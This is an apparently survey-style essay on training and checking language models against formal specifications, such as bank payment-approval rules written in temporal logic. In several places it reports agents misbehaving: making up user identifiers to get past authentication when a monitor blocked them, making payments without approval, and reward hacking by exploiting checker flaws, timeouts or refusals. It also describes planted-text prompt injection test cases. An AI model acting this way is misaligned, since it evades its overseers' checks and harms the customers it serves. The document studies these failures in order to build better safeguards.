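# Training Language Models to Comply with Domain Knowledge and Formal Specifications

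## Specifications, domain theories and training by automatic feedback

Training by automatic feedback is a way of teaching a language model to follow exact rules, such as traffic laws for a vehicle, the contract of a computer program or a company's procedures for handling money. Developers write the rules in a form that a program can test. The program checks the model's outputs, and developers use the results to train the model further. Whatever the rules or training method, the program checks only individual outputs, so a model can pass ten thousand checks and still break a rule later.

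General knowledge of banking is not enough to make a model follow a particular bank's rules. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four current models 50 tasks at two simulated banks, with eight attempts at each task. The models plainly had general banking knowledge, since they reached an acceptable main decision in 574 of 800 attempts at the tasks without a conversation. But at one bank, an employee had to approve certain payments through a review queue, and each approval covered one action and one amount. On nine tasks with this rule, Gemini 4 Argon broke it in 17 of the 64 attempts in which it made a payment, GPT-6.1 Sol in 13 of 63, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11 of 61 and Grok 4.7 in none of 67. In one run, Gemini read that a revised request was still pending, then transferred $51,800 when the bank had authorised only $43,650. In another run of the same task it waited, so it was able to follow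 the rule but did so only some of the time.

An organisation's rules can also be arbitrary, so a model could not learn them from a textbook. The bank policy in *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) requires the assistant to look up each customer's identity by email even when the customer has already given a client number. *Learning on the Job* (2026) notes that organisations have much internal knowledge that was never in a model's training data. Models often fail even when they are given the relevant rules. In *τ-Knowledge*, Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) spread a fictional bank's rules over 698 documents. In one condition, they gave each model exactly the documents that the task required, and the best model of early 2026 still completed only 39.69% of the tasks. The top score on Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a public leaderboard for this kind of task, is now 51.3%.

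### Requirements, specifications and checkers

The requirement is what the bank wants, and a formal specification states it in a language with exact meaning so that a program can decide whether an output meets it. The specification for the payment rule might be that every payment in the trace (the recorded sequence of an agent's actions and their results) comes after a granted approval for the same recipient and amount. Temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually", suits rules of this form.

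Writing the rule as a specification forces decisions that the English sentence left open, such as whether approval for $10,000 covers a payment of $9,979.53. Only the bank can say which reading it intended. Sol made five payments that were each $20.47 less than the approved amount. All five counted as failures because Rupawalla's rule required the same amount, but they would have passed if it had required "at most" that amount.

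In *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) print a written policy beside its formal version. The policy allows a shop to issue refunds only to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. The formula accepts a refund if the payment method matches the one on the order, or if the method's identifier contains the text "gift_card". Kamath and colleagues call this a faithful translation, and it stopped the fraud they tested, in which a customer tried to divert a refund to PayPal. But the formula omits the word "existing", so it would accept a gift card that doesn't exist, though another part of the shop's software may catch the error.

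A domain theory is broader than a specification. It holds the facts and rules of a field in a form that a machine can reason with. Shi and colleagues generated their bank's documents from something close to one, a structured table of products with values such as fees and interest rates, which they liken to a system of constraints. A program can use such a table to work out that only one savings account has a rate below 3%, early direct deposit and no overdraft fee, and can reject a recommendation of any other. A theory of bookkeeping would catch an accounting mistake that no approval rule forbids and that Rupawalla saw in all four models. In 27 of 32 attempts, they credited a customer with sums from which they had already deducted the processing fees, then charged the fees again.

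A checker is any program that judges an output against a specification or a domain theory. Examples include compilers, proof assistants and rule engines, as well as solvers, which decide whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, and model checkers, which explore the states a system can reach. A violation is an output, or a step within it, that the checker finds contrary to the specification. *AgentOrca* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2025) built a checker for a bank and four other services by writing every rule both as English in the agent's prompt and as code. One rule is that a transfer must not exceed the available balance. The code tests whether each action's conditions held and whether the final database is right. It also tests whether the agent made the necessary look-ups first, because an agent that skips them can still guess correctly.

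Many checkers return a certificate with the verdict, such as a counterexample, the location of an error, or a proof. Similarly, in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), when an assistant asks to validate a $1,000 transfer from an account that holds $180, the validation tool rejects the transfer and returns the reason, insufficient funds. The customer corrects the amount to $50, and the assistant validates and sends that. In *FormalJudge* (2026), agents received a list of the conditions they had violated, with explanations, and tried again for up to three rounds. Safety accuracy rose from 30.8% to 49.4% for Qwen-7B and from 34.3% to 74.2% for Qwen-14B, while feedback from the baseline methods brought no improvement.

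### The training loop

Those agents improved only for the length of one task. A lasting gain requires changing the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. In each round of training, the model produces outputs for a batch of prompts, and a checker judges each output. Software turns the verdicts into a training signal, which may be a ranking, a score or a penalty. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the weights to make outputs with better verdicts more likely, and the updated model is used for the next round.

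*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) applies this loop to agents that carry out procedures with several tools. Its checker tests the finished trace against a list of temporal-logic constraints and returns the weighted share that the trace satisfies. An attempt with one step out of order therefore scores higher than one that skips half the procedure. This compliance score made up half of the reward, and the rest came from the correctness of the final answer and similarity to a reference trace. Training on 4,800 graded attempts raised average compliance over 360 test tasks from 0.562 to 0.775 and correct answers from 13.4% to 57.2%, though the trained model still broke some rules.

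### How verdicts change the weights

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest method. The model trains on example answers and learns to reproduce them token by token (a token is a word or part of a word). A checker can filter the examples, keeping only those that pass. During training, the model always continues from correct text, so it never practises on its own mistakes. In use, it continues from its own output, which may contain mistakes. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) gives this mismatch as one reason to use reinforcement learning for problems with many steps.

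Preference optimisation trains a model on comparisons between answers. In its usual form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), each prompt comes with a preferred answer and a rejected one. Training makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, using a loss that compares both answers' probabilities with those under the original model. A person can rank the answers, or a checker can do so by counting how many specifications each one satisfies. DPO needs no separate model to score answers, and as Türkoğlu (2026) explains in *Large Language Models*, it does not generate fresh answers during training, which saves work. However, each pair records only which answer was preferred, so a rejected answer that broke one rule is recorded the same way as one that broke nine. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) rejects DPO for the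 similar reason that it does not naturally fit rewards that come as measurements.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses the score directly. The model tries, a program computes a reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) named the method in *Tülu 3*, where they added it as a last stage after supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They wrote a small verification function for each type of instruction and rewarded the model only when the function confirmed that the answer complied. In their 8-billion-parameter model, accuracy rose from 84.3% to 87.6% on school mathematics and from 81.1% to 82.4% on instruction-following. They also tried adding a learned reward model's score to the program's reward, but the program's reward alone worked better. Within months, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which Türkoğlu describes, made a much larger gain,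 from 15.6% to 77.9% on a mathematics competition, using rewards from simple rules.

A score alone does not show whether an attempt was good for its prompt. Older methods trained a second network, a critic, to predict the final reward from a partial output, and *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) notes that this is hard for a half-finished program or proof. Group-relative training (GRPO) drops the critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average, usually adjusting for the spread of the scores. Training then makes above-average answers more likely and below-average answers less likely. If every answer gets the same score, none differs from the average, and the model learns nothing from that prompt. Elkoussy and Perez encountered a similar problem. On their hardest pattern, branches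 inside nested loops, the model could not produce even a partial trace, so the reward could not guide its training, and correctness stayed at zero.

Updating every weight of a large model takes a lot of memory. Low-rank adapters avoid most of this memory use by freezing the original weights and training only small matrices added alongside them. Elkoussy and Perez trained a 4-billion-parameter model this way on a single desktop-sized machine in about two weeks. Türkoğlu says that a variant that also compresses the frozen weights can fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model in under 48 gigabytes of memory, but that its inventors did not establish that it matches full fine-tuning at that size.

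Most of these recipes also penalize drift from the original model, with a penalty that grows as the new model's output probabilities move further from the original's. Srivastava and Aggarwal warn that without this penalty, a model can start producing gibberish that exploits a flaw in the reward. In a milder case, Lambert and colleagues found that weakening the penalty made the model drift further and usually lowered its average score across all their tests. Some drift is unavoidable, because the model has to change to learn the rule. In the training of *Olmo 3* (2025), an open 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, drift grew gradually while rewards rose. Elkoussy and Perez set their penalty weight very low, at 0.001.

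### Blocking a violation or training against it

A bank can stop unapproved payments immediately, without training a model, by placing the checker between the model and the payment system and refusing every call that breaks the rule. Kamath and colleagues built a run-time check of this kind, Agent-C, which uses a solver to test each tool call as the model generates it and makes the model generate another if the call would violate the specification. In simulated retail and airline tasks, conformance to policy rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Agent-C does not change the models themselves, so they would behave as before if it were switched off. *MENTOR* (2026) describes a newer shield that derives its checks from a written manual and can either send the agent advice as text or suppress the tokens of an unsafe call.

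Blocking a non-compliant call does not complete the customer's task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), highlights an experiment in which a monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings fewer than 5% of tasks ended both safely and correctly. The agents made up user identifiers to get past authentication, or found another unsafe route. With Agent-C, by contrast, GPT-5's task success rose from 66.1% to 70.6%. Dantas and colleagues attribute this to Agent-C replacing non-compliant calls with compliant ones. That seems the most likely explanation, but the 5% figure comes from a single study, and they rate the certainty of most of the field's main claims as very low.

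Some rules are hard to enforce by blocking actions. A rule that every search must eventually lead to a citation cannot be broken until the run ends, so Elkoussy and Perez score such rules afterwards. These rules are easy to use in training because the checker evaluates the whole trace before it gives a reward. Blocking can also do damage if it stops a transaction after money has left one account but before it reaches the other.

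Training changes what the model tends to do, even where there is no checker, but it doesn't guarantee that the next output will comply. An average compliance of 0.775 doesn't justify letting a model move money unsupervised. Trained behavior is also slow to correct. When the bank changes its approval limit, it can edit a run-time rule in minutes, but it has to retrain a model that was trained on the old limit. *LAD-VF* (2025) takes an intermediate approach, keeping the weights fixed and automatically revising the prompt from a verifier's feedback.

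A developer can use the same specification to check an agent's calls at run time and to train a model, as Elkoussy and Perez did. A run-time check that blocked a violating call once and warned the agent raised compliance in five of seven models. A stricter version, which ended the run after repeated violations, was the worst setting for four of the seven. They trained a different and much smaller model, so their results don't show whether blocking or training does more for the same agent.

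### Programs, people and models as judges

Human raters can judge things that nobody has formalised, such as whether a refusal was tactful, but they are few and slow. InstructGPT, the best-known early system, learned from the rankings of about 40 people, most of them English speakers. Türkoğlu notes that they did not represent everyone the model would serve. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) work on subjects where experts can assess only a small number of outputs. They train against a stand-in for the expert, stop when the model begins to exploit it, and go back to the expert for fresh judgments. For the model Haiku 4.5, this matched the usual result with a tenth of the expert's work. When a program does the grading, judgments don't have to be rationed this way because it can grade every attempt.

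Language models can also grade at scale, and they can judge against rules written in plain language. Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an early example, trained a model on feedback guided by a list of written principles. Dantas and colleagues object that two principles may conflict and that nobody can prove compliance with any of them. A model that produces an unsafe plan may also defend the plan when asked to review it. Current judges are fairly consistent with one another. Rupawalla had Sol and Opus grade the same attempts, and they agreed on 97.0% of the criteria in single-turn tasks and 96.4% in conversations. The few disagreements still changed which model had the highest average score in conversations, and two judges can agree and both be wrong.

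A program that checks answers gives the same result every time, but it checks only what its author specified. To test whether answers about software were based on evidence, Elkoussy and Perez required every name, path and number in an answer to appear in some tool's output. This rule passed 20.9% of answers, while a language model judging the same traces passed 6.4%. Part of the problem is that a refusal contains no names, so it passes automatically. Using the rule as a training reward would therefore reward the model for refusing.

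Many evaluations use both programs and language models as graders. Rupawalla's programs check which payments went out and whether approval came first, and a language model judges the parts of the work that can be right in more than one way.

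## The kinds of violation a checker can detect

The violations a checker can detect depend on what it examines. It can detect a missing digit in an account number from a single output. It needs the order of events to detect that a payment went out before anyone approved it, and at least two answers to detect that an assistant contradicted itself. The table sorts violations by what the checker needs to examine. In the formulas, an arrow means "if … then" and ∈ means "is one of".

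| Violation | What the checker examines | Formula | Suitable checker | Example | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form and type | One output | output ∈ valid forms | Parser, compiler, schema validator | The word "fifty" where a number belongs | Wrong values in a valid form |
| Values and invariants | One output, with its input or current records | amount ≤ balance; atoms in = atoms out | Rule engine, solver | Paying $500 from a $400 account | The right sum to the wrong person |
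| Contract | A program on all permitted inputs | precondition → postcondition | Program verifier, proof assistant | A transfer that debits one account and credits none | A postcondition that is too weak |
| Contradiction | Two or more answers | sparrow → bird | Ontology reasoner, solver | Affirming "sparrow" and denying "bird" | Answers that agree and are all wrong |
| Order and timing | A trace | always (transfer → earlier approval) | Run-time monitor, model checker | Paying first and asking for approval afterwards | Events missing from the trace |
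| Permission | An action and its context | action → allowed (person, object, situation) | Policy engine | Opening another customer's statement | Facts missing from the context |
| Grounding | An answer and all tool outputs | each item in the answer ∈ tool outputs | Text matcher | Quoting a fee that no document contains | Real items joined in a false claim |

### Form, values and contracts

*AgentTrustCI* (2026), a set of tests for agents written in Java, includes a very simple checker of form. For each tool call, it tests whether the agent may use the tool, whether every required parameter has a value, whether the call contains a forbidden parameter, and whether each parameter with a fixed list of options holds one of them. It stops at the first violation and returns a verdict that names it, such as a missing parameter. This is enough for a test that developers run before releasing software,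 but it would make a poor graded reward because the checker reports a single failure whether a trace has one fault or four.

Type rules catch many errors that grammar rules miss. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025) examined TypeScript programs written by open-weight models. Of the compilation errors, 6% were syntax errors and 94% were type errors. In one program, CodeLlama 34B passed a number to a function that accepts only text. A syntax checker accepts that line because it is grammatical, but a type checker rejects it. Mündler and colleagues then applied the type rules during generation, blocking any continuation that could not lead to a well-typed program. Compilation errors fell by more than half, but the number of working programs rose by only 3.5% to 5.5% when the models wrote or translated code, since a program that compiles can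 still compute the wrong thing.

The same gap appears when models copy facts into forms. In *The Structured Output Benchmark*, Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026) asked 21 models to extract data from documents and transcripts in a set format. GPT-5.4, which had the best overall score, produced a valid form 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values and 46.9% of its complete answers exactly matched the answer key. Some of these errors are only differences of wording, such as "United States" where the key had "American". Singh and colleagues also switched off the models' extended reasoning where they could. But some errors were invented details, which a format validator would accept. For example, one answer called a musician an "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist".

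A program needs something to compare a value with before it can check it. An overdraft check needs the account balance, but a check on a chemical reaction needs only the input, because reactions do not create or destroy atoms and a program can count them on both sides. In *Electron flow matching for generative reaction mechanism prediction obeying conservation laws*, Joung, Fong and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a model that writes the products of a reaction step as text. Although both had trained on more than a million balanced steps, only 31.4% and 30.1% of their predictions, respectively, kept all the heavy atoms (those other than hydrogen), and only 14.3% and 17.3% also kept every proton and electron.

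Joung and colleagues' own model, FlowER, cannot break this rule, because it only moves electrons around a fixed set of atoms. But about 5% of its predictions were not valid molecules, and a few had an oxygen atom with four bonds. Its first guess at a whole reaction pathway was right 88.8% of the time, compared with 92.0% for one of the text models, though FlowER did better than that model when each could make several guesses. Enforcing an invariant excludes only the answers that violate it, so many wrong answers remain possible. A model in training can also meet a required count in a silly way. *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry* (2025) mentions one example, inserting peroxides to reach the right number of oxygen atoms.

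A contract covers everything a program might do with its permitted inputs. Its precondition must hold before the program runs, and its postcondition must hold afterwards. Suppose the precondition of a bank's transfer function is that the amount is positive and no larger than the balance, and the postcondition is that the two accounts together hold as much as before. A function that debits the sender without crediting the recipient violates this contract, and a program verifier such as Dafny can detect the fault without running the function. But a function that does nothing satisfies the contract. To exclude it, the developer has to add to the postcondition that the sender's balance falls by the amount and the recipient's rises by the same amount.

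### Comparing answers and runs

Suppose a model answers yes to "Is this a sparrow?" and no to "Is this a bird?" Either answer could be right on its own, but they conflict because every sparrow is a bird. To detect the conflict, a checker needs both answers and that rule. Mousavi and Termehchy (2023), in *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, proposed taking such rules from ontologies, which are formal descriptions of a field's concepts and how they relate. One of their examples is that every employee is a person.

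They compare an inconsistent model to a personnel database that lists two social security numbers for one person. There are usually several ways to repair such a database, and the rule alone does not determine which is correct. Likewise, a checker can show that at least one of the sparrow answers is wrong but not which. Training against contradictions therefore needs some other source of truth, since a model that answers no to both questions when shown a sparrow is consistent but wrong.

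Checking some rules requires comparing whole runs. Suppose an assistant must not reveal anything about one customer's balance to another. A reply such as "that account can't accept transfers today" doesn't state the balance but may still leak information about it. To find out, a tester has to repeat the conversation with a different hidden balance and see whether the reply changes. In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) use the title term for requirements on sets of traces. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) surveys the logics that can express them and gives information flow and robustness as examples. AgentLTL, the rule language of Elkoussy and Perez, cannot express them because it evaluates one trace at a time.

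### Permission and grounding

A customer may open her own bank statement but not her neighbour's, although the two tool calls differ only in the account number. A permission checker therefore needs data on who is making the call and who owns what. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), developers write permit, require and forbid rules for each tool. One test in a shop example is whether an order belongs to the logged-in customer. The rules use a snapshot of the shop's database and a journal of earlier events. Text in a tool's output does not count as evidence, so an agent cannot get a call approved by pointing to a message that claims the customer agreed. The customer has to confirm on a trusted screen.

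*LedgerAgent* (2026) similarly stores what the tools have returned in a structured record, and checks ownership, status and payment details against that record before any call that changes data. This works only when the record contains the facts needed to detect a violation. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) studies cases where those facts are missing. For example, an agent might share a file with a colleague when nothing in the conversation or the tool results shows that the file is confidential. A checker that reads only the trace would also miss this violation. The paper proposes Sentinel, which keeps a model of the organisation's data and policies, simulates how each call would change it, and tests the result against seven invariants. Such a checker could also supply a training signal, but unless the model can look up the missing fact, penalties can only make it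 more reluctant to share files.

Grounding rules compare an answer with everything the tools returned. When Elkoussy and Perez applied their rule to questions about where functions were defined, Qwen3.5-397B with the default prompt answered correctly in 49.7% of runs, but none of those answers passed. A check of the answers alone would have missed these violations. Their rule lets refusals through, and it matches items rather than claims, so "Your savings account pays 4.1%" would pass if 4.1% appeared anywhere in the tool outputs, even as a mortgage rate.

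### A bank transfer, step by step

The usual checker for rules about the order of events is a monitor, which reads a trace one event at a time. Unlike a model checker, a monitor doesn't need a complete model of the system, so it also works on systems whose internal workings nobody can describe, such as language models.

Consider an invented bank assistant with four rules:

- Identity: no transfer happens until the customer passes an identity check. *(no transfer) until identified*
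- Approval: an employee approves the recipient and amount before every transfer. *always (transfer → earlier matching approval)*
- Receipt: the assistant sends a receipt within two steps of every transfer. *always (transfer → receipt within two steps)*
- Dispute: every dispute is eventually closed. *always (dispute → eventually closed)*

A customer wants to dispute a card charge and pay a builder $900. The table gives the state of each rule after each event.

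| Step | Event | Identity | Approval | Receipt | Dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer passes the identity check | Satisfied | Unbroken | Unbroken | Unbroken |
| 2 | The assistant opens the dispute | Satisfied | Unbroken | Unbroken | Closure due |
| 3 | An employee approves $900 for the builder | Satisfied | Unbroken | Unbroken | Closure due |
| 4 | The assistant transfers $900 | Satisfied | Unbroken | Receipt due | Closure due |
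| 5 | The assistant sends a receipt | Satisfied | Unbroken | Unbroken | Closure due |
| 6 | The assistant transfers another $50 for materials | Satisfied | Broken | Receipt due | Closure due |
| 7 | The assistant sends a receipt | Satisfied | Broken | Unbroken | Closure due |
| End | The customer leaves | Satisfied | Broken | Satisfied | Broken |

After step 1, nothing can break the identity rule, so the monitor can stop tracking it. A later transfer can still break the approval rule, even though the $900 transfer has its approval. The transfer at step 6 breaks it because it has no approval, and approval at step 7 would come too late.

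*Agents as Software* (2026) illustrates such a monitor with a refund. After each step, the monitor updates a list of established facts and a list of things that must happen before the refund. It blocks a $127 refund because the return's status is "not_shipped" and the rule requires "received". The call was correctly formed, so a check of form alone would have allowed it.

### Safety and liveness

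The approval rule is a safety property. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) defines the term: if an execution violates a safety property, it has some finite prefix that no continuation can repair. Here that prefix is steps 1 to 6.

The dispute rule is a liveness rule. Alpern and Schneider define a liveness property as one that every finite prefix can be extended to satisfy. The assistant could still close the dispute at step 7 or 700 steps later, so an unfinished trace never breaks the rule.

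Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. The identity rule contains one of each, because "until" in standard temporal logic forbids a transfer before the identity check and requires the check to happen eventually. If a customer asks about opening hours and leaves without identifying herself, that trace breaks the rule even though no money moved. The bank probably didn't intend that, so its developers would need a weaker form of "until".

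The receipt rule is a safety rule because it has a deadline. Once two steps pass without a receipt, nothing later can undo the violation. Without the deadline, the rule would be a liveness rule. Adding a deadline to the dispute rule would likewise let a monitor catch a neglected dispute while someone can still act on it.

The difference limits what a run-time check can guarantee. Kamath and colleagues prove that if a trace satisfies the specification before a tool call, it still does after any call their system allows. If no proposed call passes within a fixed number of attempts, the system reports an error. This guarantee suits the approval rule well. But a check that evaluated every prefix as though the trace ended there would never let the assistant open a dispute, because the trace would then contain a dispute without a closure. Only a check on a complete plan or a finished trace can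 determine whether the dispute rule is satisfied. Of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed, 15 check before execution, eight during it and six afterwards.

Temporal logic originally described systems that run forever, and some formulas change their meaning when a trace ends. In *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, De Giacomo and Vardi show that "always eventually" then means only that something holds at the last step. For example, "always, eventually, no dispute is open" means that a bank keeps clearing its backlog if the system never stops, but in a finished conversation it means only that no dispute is open when the customer leaves. They add that "liveness" is not quite the right word for finite traces, because it usually refers to properties that can't be decided from any finite run.

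Someone also has to decide where the trace ends. If an employee closes the dispute the morning after the conversation, a trace of the conversation violates the rule, but a trace of the whole case satisfies it. A developer who trains only on conversations would penalize the assistant for not doing the employee's job.

Plain temporal logic also cannot add up quantities. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, gives the example of a limit on the rate of false alarms over a moving window of time. A bank's limit on total transfers per day has the same problem and needs either a richer logic with arithmetic or a special encoding.

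### Verdicts other than pass and fail

While a trace is still running, many rules have neither passed nor failed. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2007) therefore uses three verdicts. A rule is true if every continuation of the trace would satisfy it, false if none would, and inconclusive otherwise. The dispute rule would always be inconclusive, which is correct but of little use to the bank. *The good, the bad, and the ugly* (2008), by the same researchers, divides "inconclusive" into "presumably true" and "presumably false". The dispute rule is then presumably false while a dispute is open and presumably true once someone closes it.

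Some verdicts stay uncertain even after more events. A solver may return "unknown" because its methods cannot settle the problem, or it may reach its time limit. If a program verifier times out, the program may be wrong, or it may be right but hard to prove. *LEANGUARD* avoids waiting for proofs during operation because the proof assistant Lean checks all proofs about a policy at build time. Checking proofs in advance doesn't help when the model's output is a new program that needs its own proof.

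Training requires a numeric reward for each of these verdicts. Suppose a model writes eight programs for one prompt, and three pass, three fail and two time out. A pass earns 1, a failure earns 0, and group-relative training compares each reward with the average. If a timeout counts as a failure, the average is 0.375, and training makes both timed-out programs less likely, even if they are correct. Over time the model would shift toward programs that are easy to verify. If a timeout counts as a pass, the average is 0.625, and training makes the timed-out programs more likely, so the model could earn rewards by writing code that makes the checker time out.

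The developer could instead leave timeouts out of training, but the model would learn little from the problems that are hardest to verify. Counting timeouts as failures seems the safest default where wrongly passing an output could do serious harm, as long as the developer tracks how often they occur. A rising rate would mean that the checker needs more time or that the model is writing more unusual code.

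Developers face a similar choice with unfinished traces. A developer might deduct a little reward for every step a dispute stays open, to encourage the assistant to close it quickly. But the assistant could most easily avoid the penalty by never opening a dispute, and a trace with no disputes satisfies the dispute rule.

### Relevance, tone and unnamed harms

An assistant can follow every rule and still fail the customer. For example, it could get approval for the $50, close the dispute and send both receipts, but pay the wrong bill because it misunderstood the request. Elkoussy and Perez measured how far compliance and correctness can diverge. Before any training or blocking, Qwen3-Next-80B had an average compliance score of 0.874 but answered correctly only 43.3% of the time, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.735 and answered correctly 94.4% of the time. They could measure this because every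 task had a known answer. Many customers' questions have no known answer, and a formula cannot test whether a reply is relevant unless someone has defined relevance for that question.

Tone is no easier to define. A program can check that an apology contains the word "sorry", but not whether it would annoy a customer who has just lost money. A developer needs people or a language model to judge that.

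The most serious gap is harm that no rule covers. Suppose the builder is a fraudster who has persuaded the customer to pay for work that will never happen. The customer's identity is genuine, an employee approved the payment, and the receipt arrived on time, so the checker detects no violation. After the first such case, the bank could write a rule that delays large payments to new recipients, but the fraudster could then ask for several small ones.

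## Translating written rules into checkable specifications

Someone has to turn the bank's manual into formulas before a program can check compliance with it. Mistakes at this step are easy to miss later because the training loop treats the formulas as correct, so compliance scores can rise while the model learns the wrong rule.

### One sentence of bank policy

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) wrote a one-page policy for a simulated banking assistant. One sentence allows the assistant to send money or schedule transfers only to recipients whom the customer has identified in the conversation or who already appear in the account's transaction history.

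To formalise this sentence, a developer first chooses the propositions, the basic statements that can be true or false. There are three for each recipient *r*: the assistant pays *r*, the customer named *r*, and *r* is in the history.

Each proposition then needs a test that a program can run. To test whether the assistant pays *r*, the program checks for a call to a payment tool with *r* as the recipient. It can look up the history in the bank's records. Checking whether the customer named *r* takes more care, because the assistant may falsely claim that she did. Yu and colleagues' system, also called NOMOS, therefore takes facts only from the customer's messages and tool results.

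The formula is now short: *always (pay r → named r or known r)*. The last step is to test it on cases with known answers.

| Case | Right answer | Formula's answer |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gives an account number and asks the assistant to pay it | Allow | Allow |
| Text planted in a document tells the assistant to pay a stranger | Block | Block |
| The customer asks the assistant to pay a bill, and the account number is only in the bill | Allow | Block |
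| Planted text tells the assistant to pay someone the customer has paid before | Block | Allow |

The formula translates the sentence faithfully but still fails the last two cases, so the bank has to change the sentence or add another. Both failures occurred in Yu and colleagues' tests. The rule blocked a genuine bill payment, and in 8 of 288 simulated attacks the assistant sent an unrequested payment to a known payee.

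Revising a program to fix one case can break another. *SCOPE* (2026) compiles policies into small programs and uses a language model to revise them. To prevent such breakage, it gives the model a list of cases the program got wrong and a list of similar cases it got right. A proposed fix must not change any of the right answers.

### Experts, language models and compilers

An expert who knows both the field and the logic can write the formulas directly, but this is slow and experts make mistakes. *RFC2TLA+* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined hand-made models of internet protocols from a public benchmark. The model of TCP, which carries most web traffic, lacked one of the transitions for closing a connection. The model of NNTP, a protocol for news articles, arranged the commands in a fixed sequence. The standard allows them in any order, so a checker built from that model would reject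 correct behaviour.

Ding and colleagues instead had a language model, GPT-5.1, draft the formal models from the standards, which run from 47,000 to 746,000 characters. GPT-5.1 reads about 30 sentences at a time and calls tools that each add or change one element, rather than writing the formal language itself. It makes three passes through the document, first for the protocol's states, then for the transitions between them, and finally for the invariants. Software rejects any call that refers to an undeclared state or contains a malformed expression. A fixed template then converts the result into TLA+, a specification language, and a model checker searches it for deadlocks and broken invariants. If the checker finds one, GPT-5.1 receives the counterexample and has up to three rounds to repair the model.

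On 14 standards, this method had F1 scores of 0.97 for states and 0.61 for transitions, compared with 0.49 and 0.21 for an earlier method. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines the share of extracted elements that are correct with the share of correct elements that the method found. Ding and colleagues also planted faults in the standards, such as a path that skips the login. The model checker caught the fault in 69 of 84 runs and passed the unaltered standards in 36 of 42. Planted faults are a good test because the correct verdict doesn't depend on a hand-made model.

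A draft can also be checked against rules that already exist. *Automatic Generation of Safety-compliant Linear Temporal Logic via Large Language Model* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoSafeLTL, a framework that translates driving directions into temporal logic. An 8-billion-parameter model writes the formula. Software converts the formula and each safety rule into automata, which are diagrams of states and transitions, and tests whether the rule permits every behaviour the formula permits. If it doesn't, the software returns a counterexample, GPT-4 explains the problem, and the smaller model tries again.

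Li and colleagues fine-tuned the small model on 200 translations, 225 syntax repairs and 50 repairs based on counterexamples. On 300 test tasks, 98% of its first drafts still violated the safety rules. The final violation rate was guaranteed to be 0%, because the framework outputs only formulas that pass. The average number of repair rounds is more informative, and fine-tuning reduced it from 16.2 to 4.3. Fine-tuning may also have reduced accuracy somewhat, since agreement with the user's request on a separate set of 1,000 tasks fell from 94.7% after the first stage to 91.1% after the last.

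NOMOS gives the language model much less freedom. It is a compiler with a fixed vocabulary of predicates, which are conditions such as "the cabin is basic economy". People write the vocabulary in advance, along with code that tests each predicate, and three customer-service domains needed 34 predicates. The language model reads each clause of the policy and may only choose a condition and the tools that it should block. It does this five times, and the compiler keeps the rules that win a majority vote. (*Beyond Single-Policy* (2026), which tests chatbots, uses a similar idea and sorts the effects of policy clauses into six types, such as permit, prohibit and disclose.)

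Simple checks then remove or repair rules that could never work. In one retail draft, the rule "authenticate the user first" blocked every tool, including the two that authenticate the customer, until the customer had been authenticated, so no conversation could proceed. Such defects affected 36.7% of the draft airline rules and 13.2% of the draft retail rules. When Yu and colleagues switched off all the checks, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 retail rules could not function.

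Yu and colleagues used the finished rules to block tool calls and did not train a model on them. In the airline tests, violations fell from 66.3% to 2.6% of the assistant's attempted changes that reached the booking system. The assistant completed 47.6% of tasks with the 10 compiled rules, 42.8% with 16 hand-written rules and 46.4% with 14 rules that a larger commercial model compiled for about a dollar. Only the gap between the 10 compiled rules and the hand-written rules was statistically significant, and Yu and colleagues sensibly don't emphasize it.

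So compiling can compete with writing rules by hand, at least on a policy of this size, but people still have to write the vocabulary, and the compiler can miss clauses without warning. It drafted rules from only 6 of the 8 sections of the airline policy and 8 of the 12 sections of the retail policy. Of the 40 violations that still got through in retail, 21 involved two clauses for which the compiler had produced no rule.

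### Valid formulas that mean something else

A syntax check tests whether the brackets match and the names exist. It doesn't compare the formula with the English sentence, so it can't detect a well-formed formula that expresses the wrong rule. When Ding and colleagues switched off the repair rounds, 39 of 42 specifications were still valid, but only 13 led to the expected verdict.

They also replaced GPT-5.1 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced valid specifications in 93.7% of runs and the expected verdict in 61.9%. In one altered standard, each side of a connection had to receive a message before it could send one, so neither could ever start. DeepSeek left out this circular wait, so the model checker found no deadlock. DeepSeek seems to have specified how such protocols normally work instead of following the altered standard. The same tendency would be a problem for a bank whose procedures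 differ from those of other banks.

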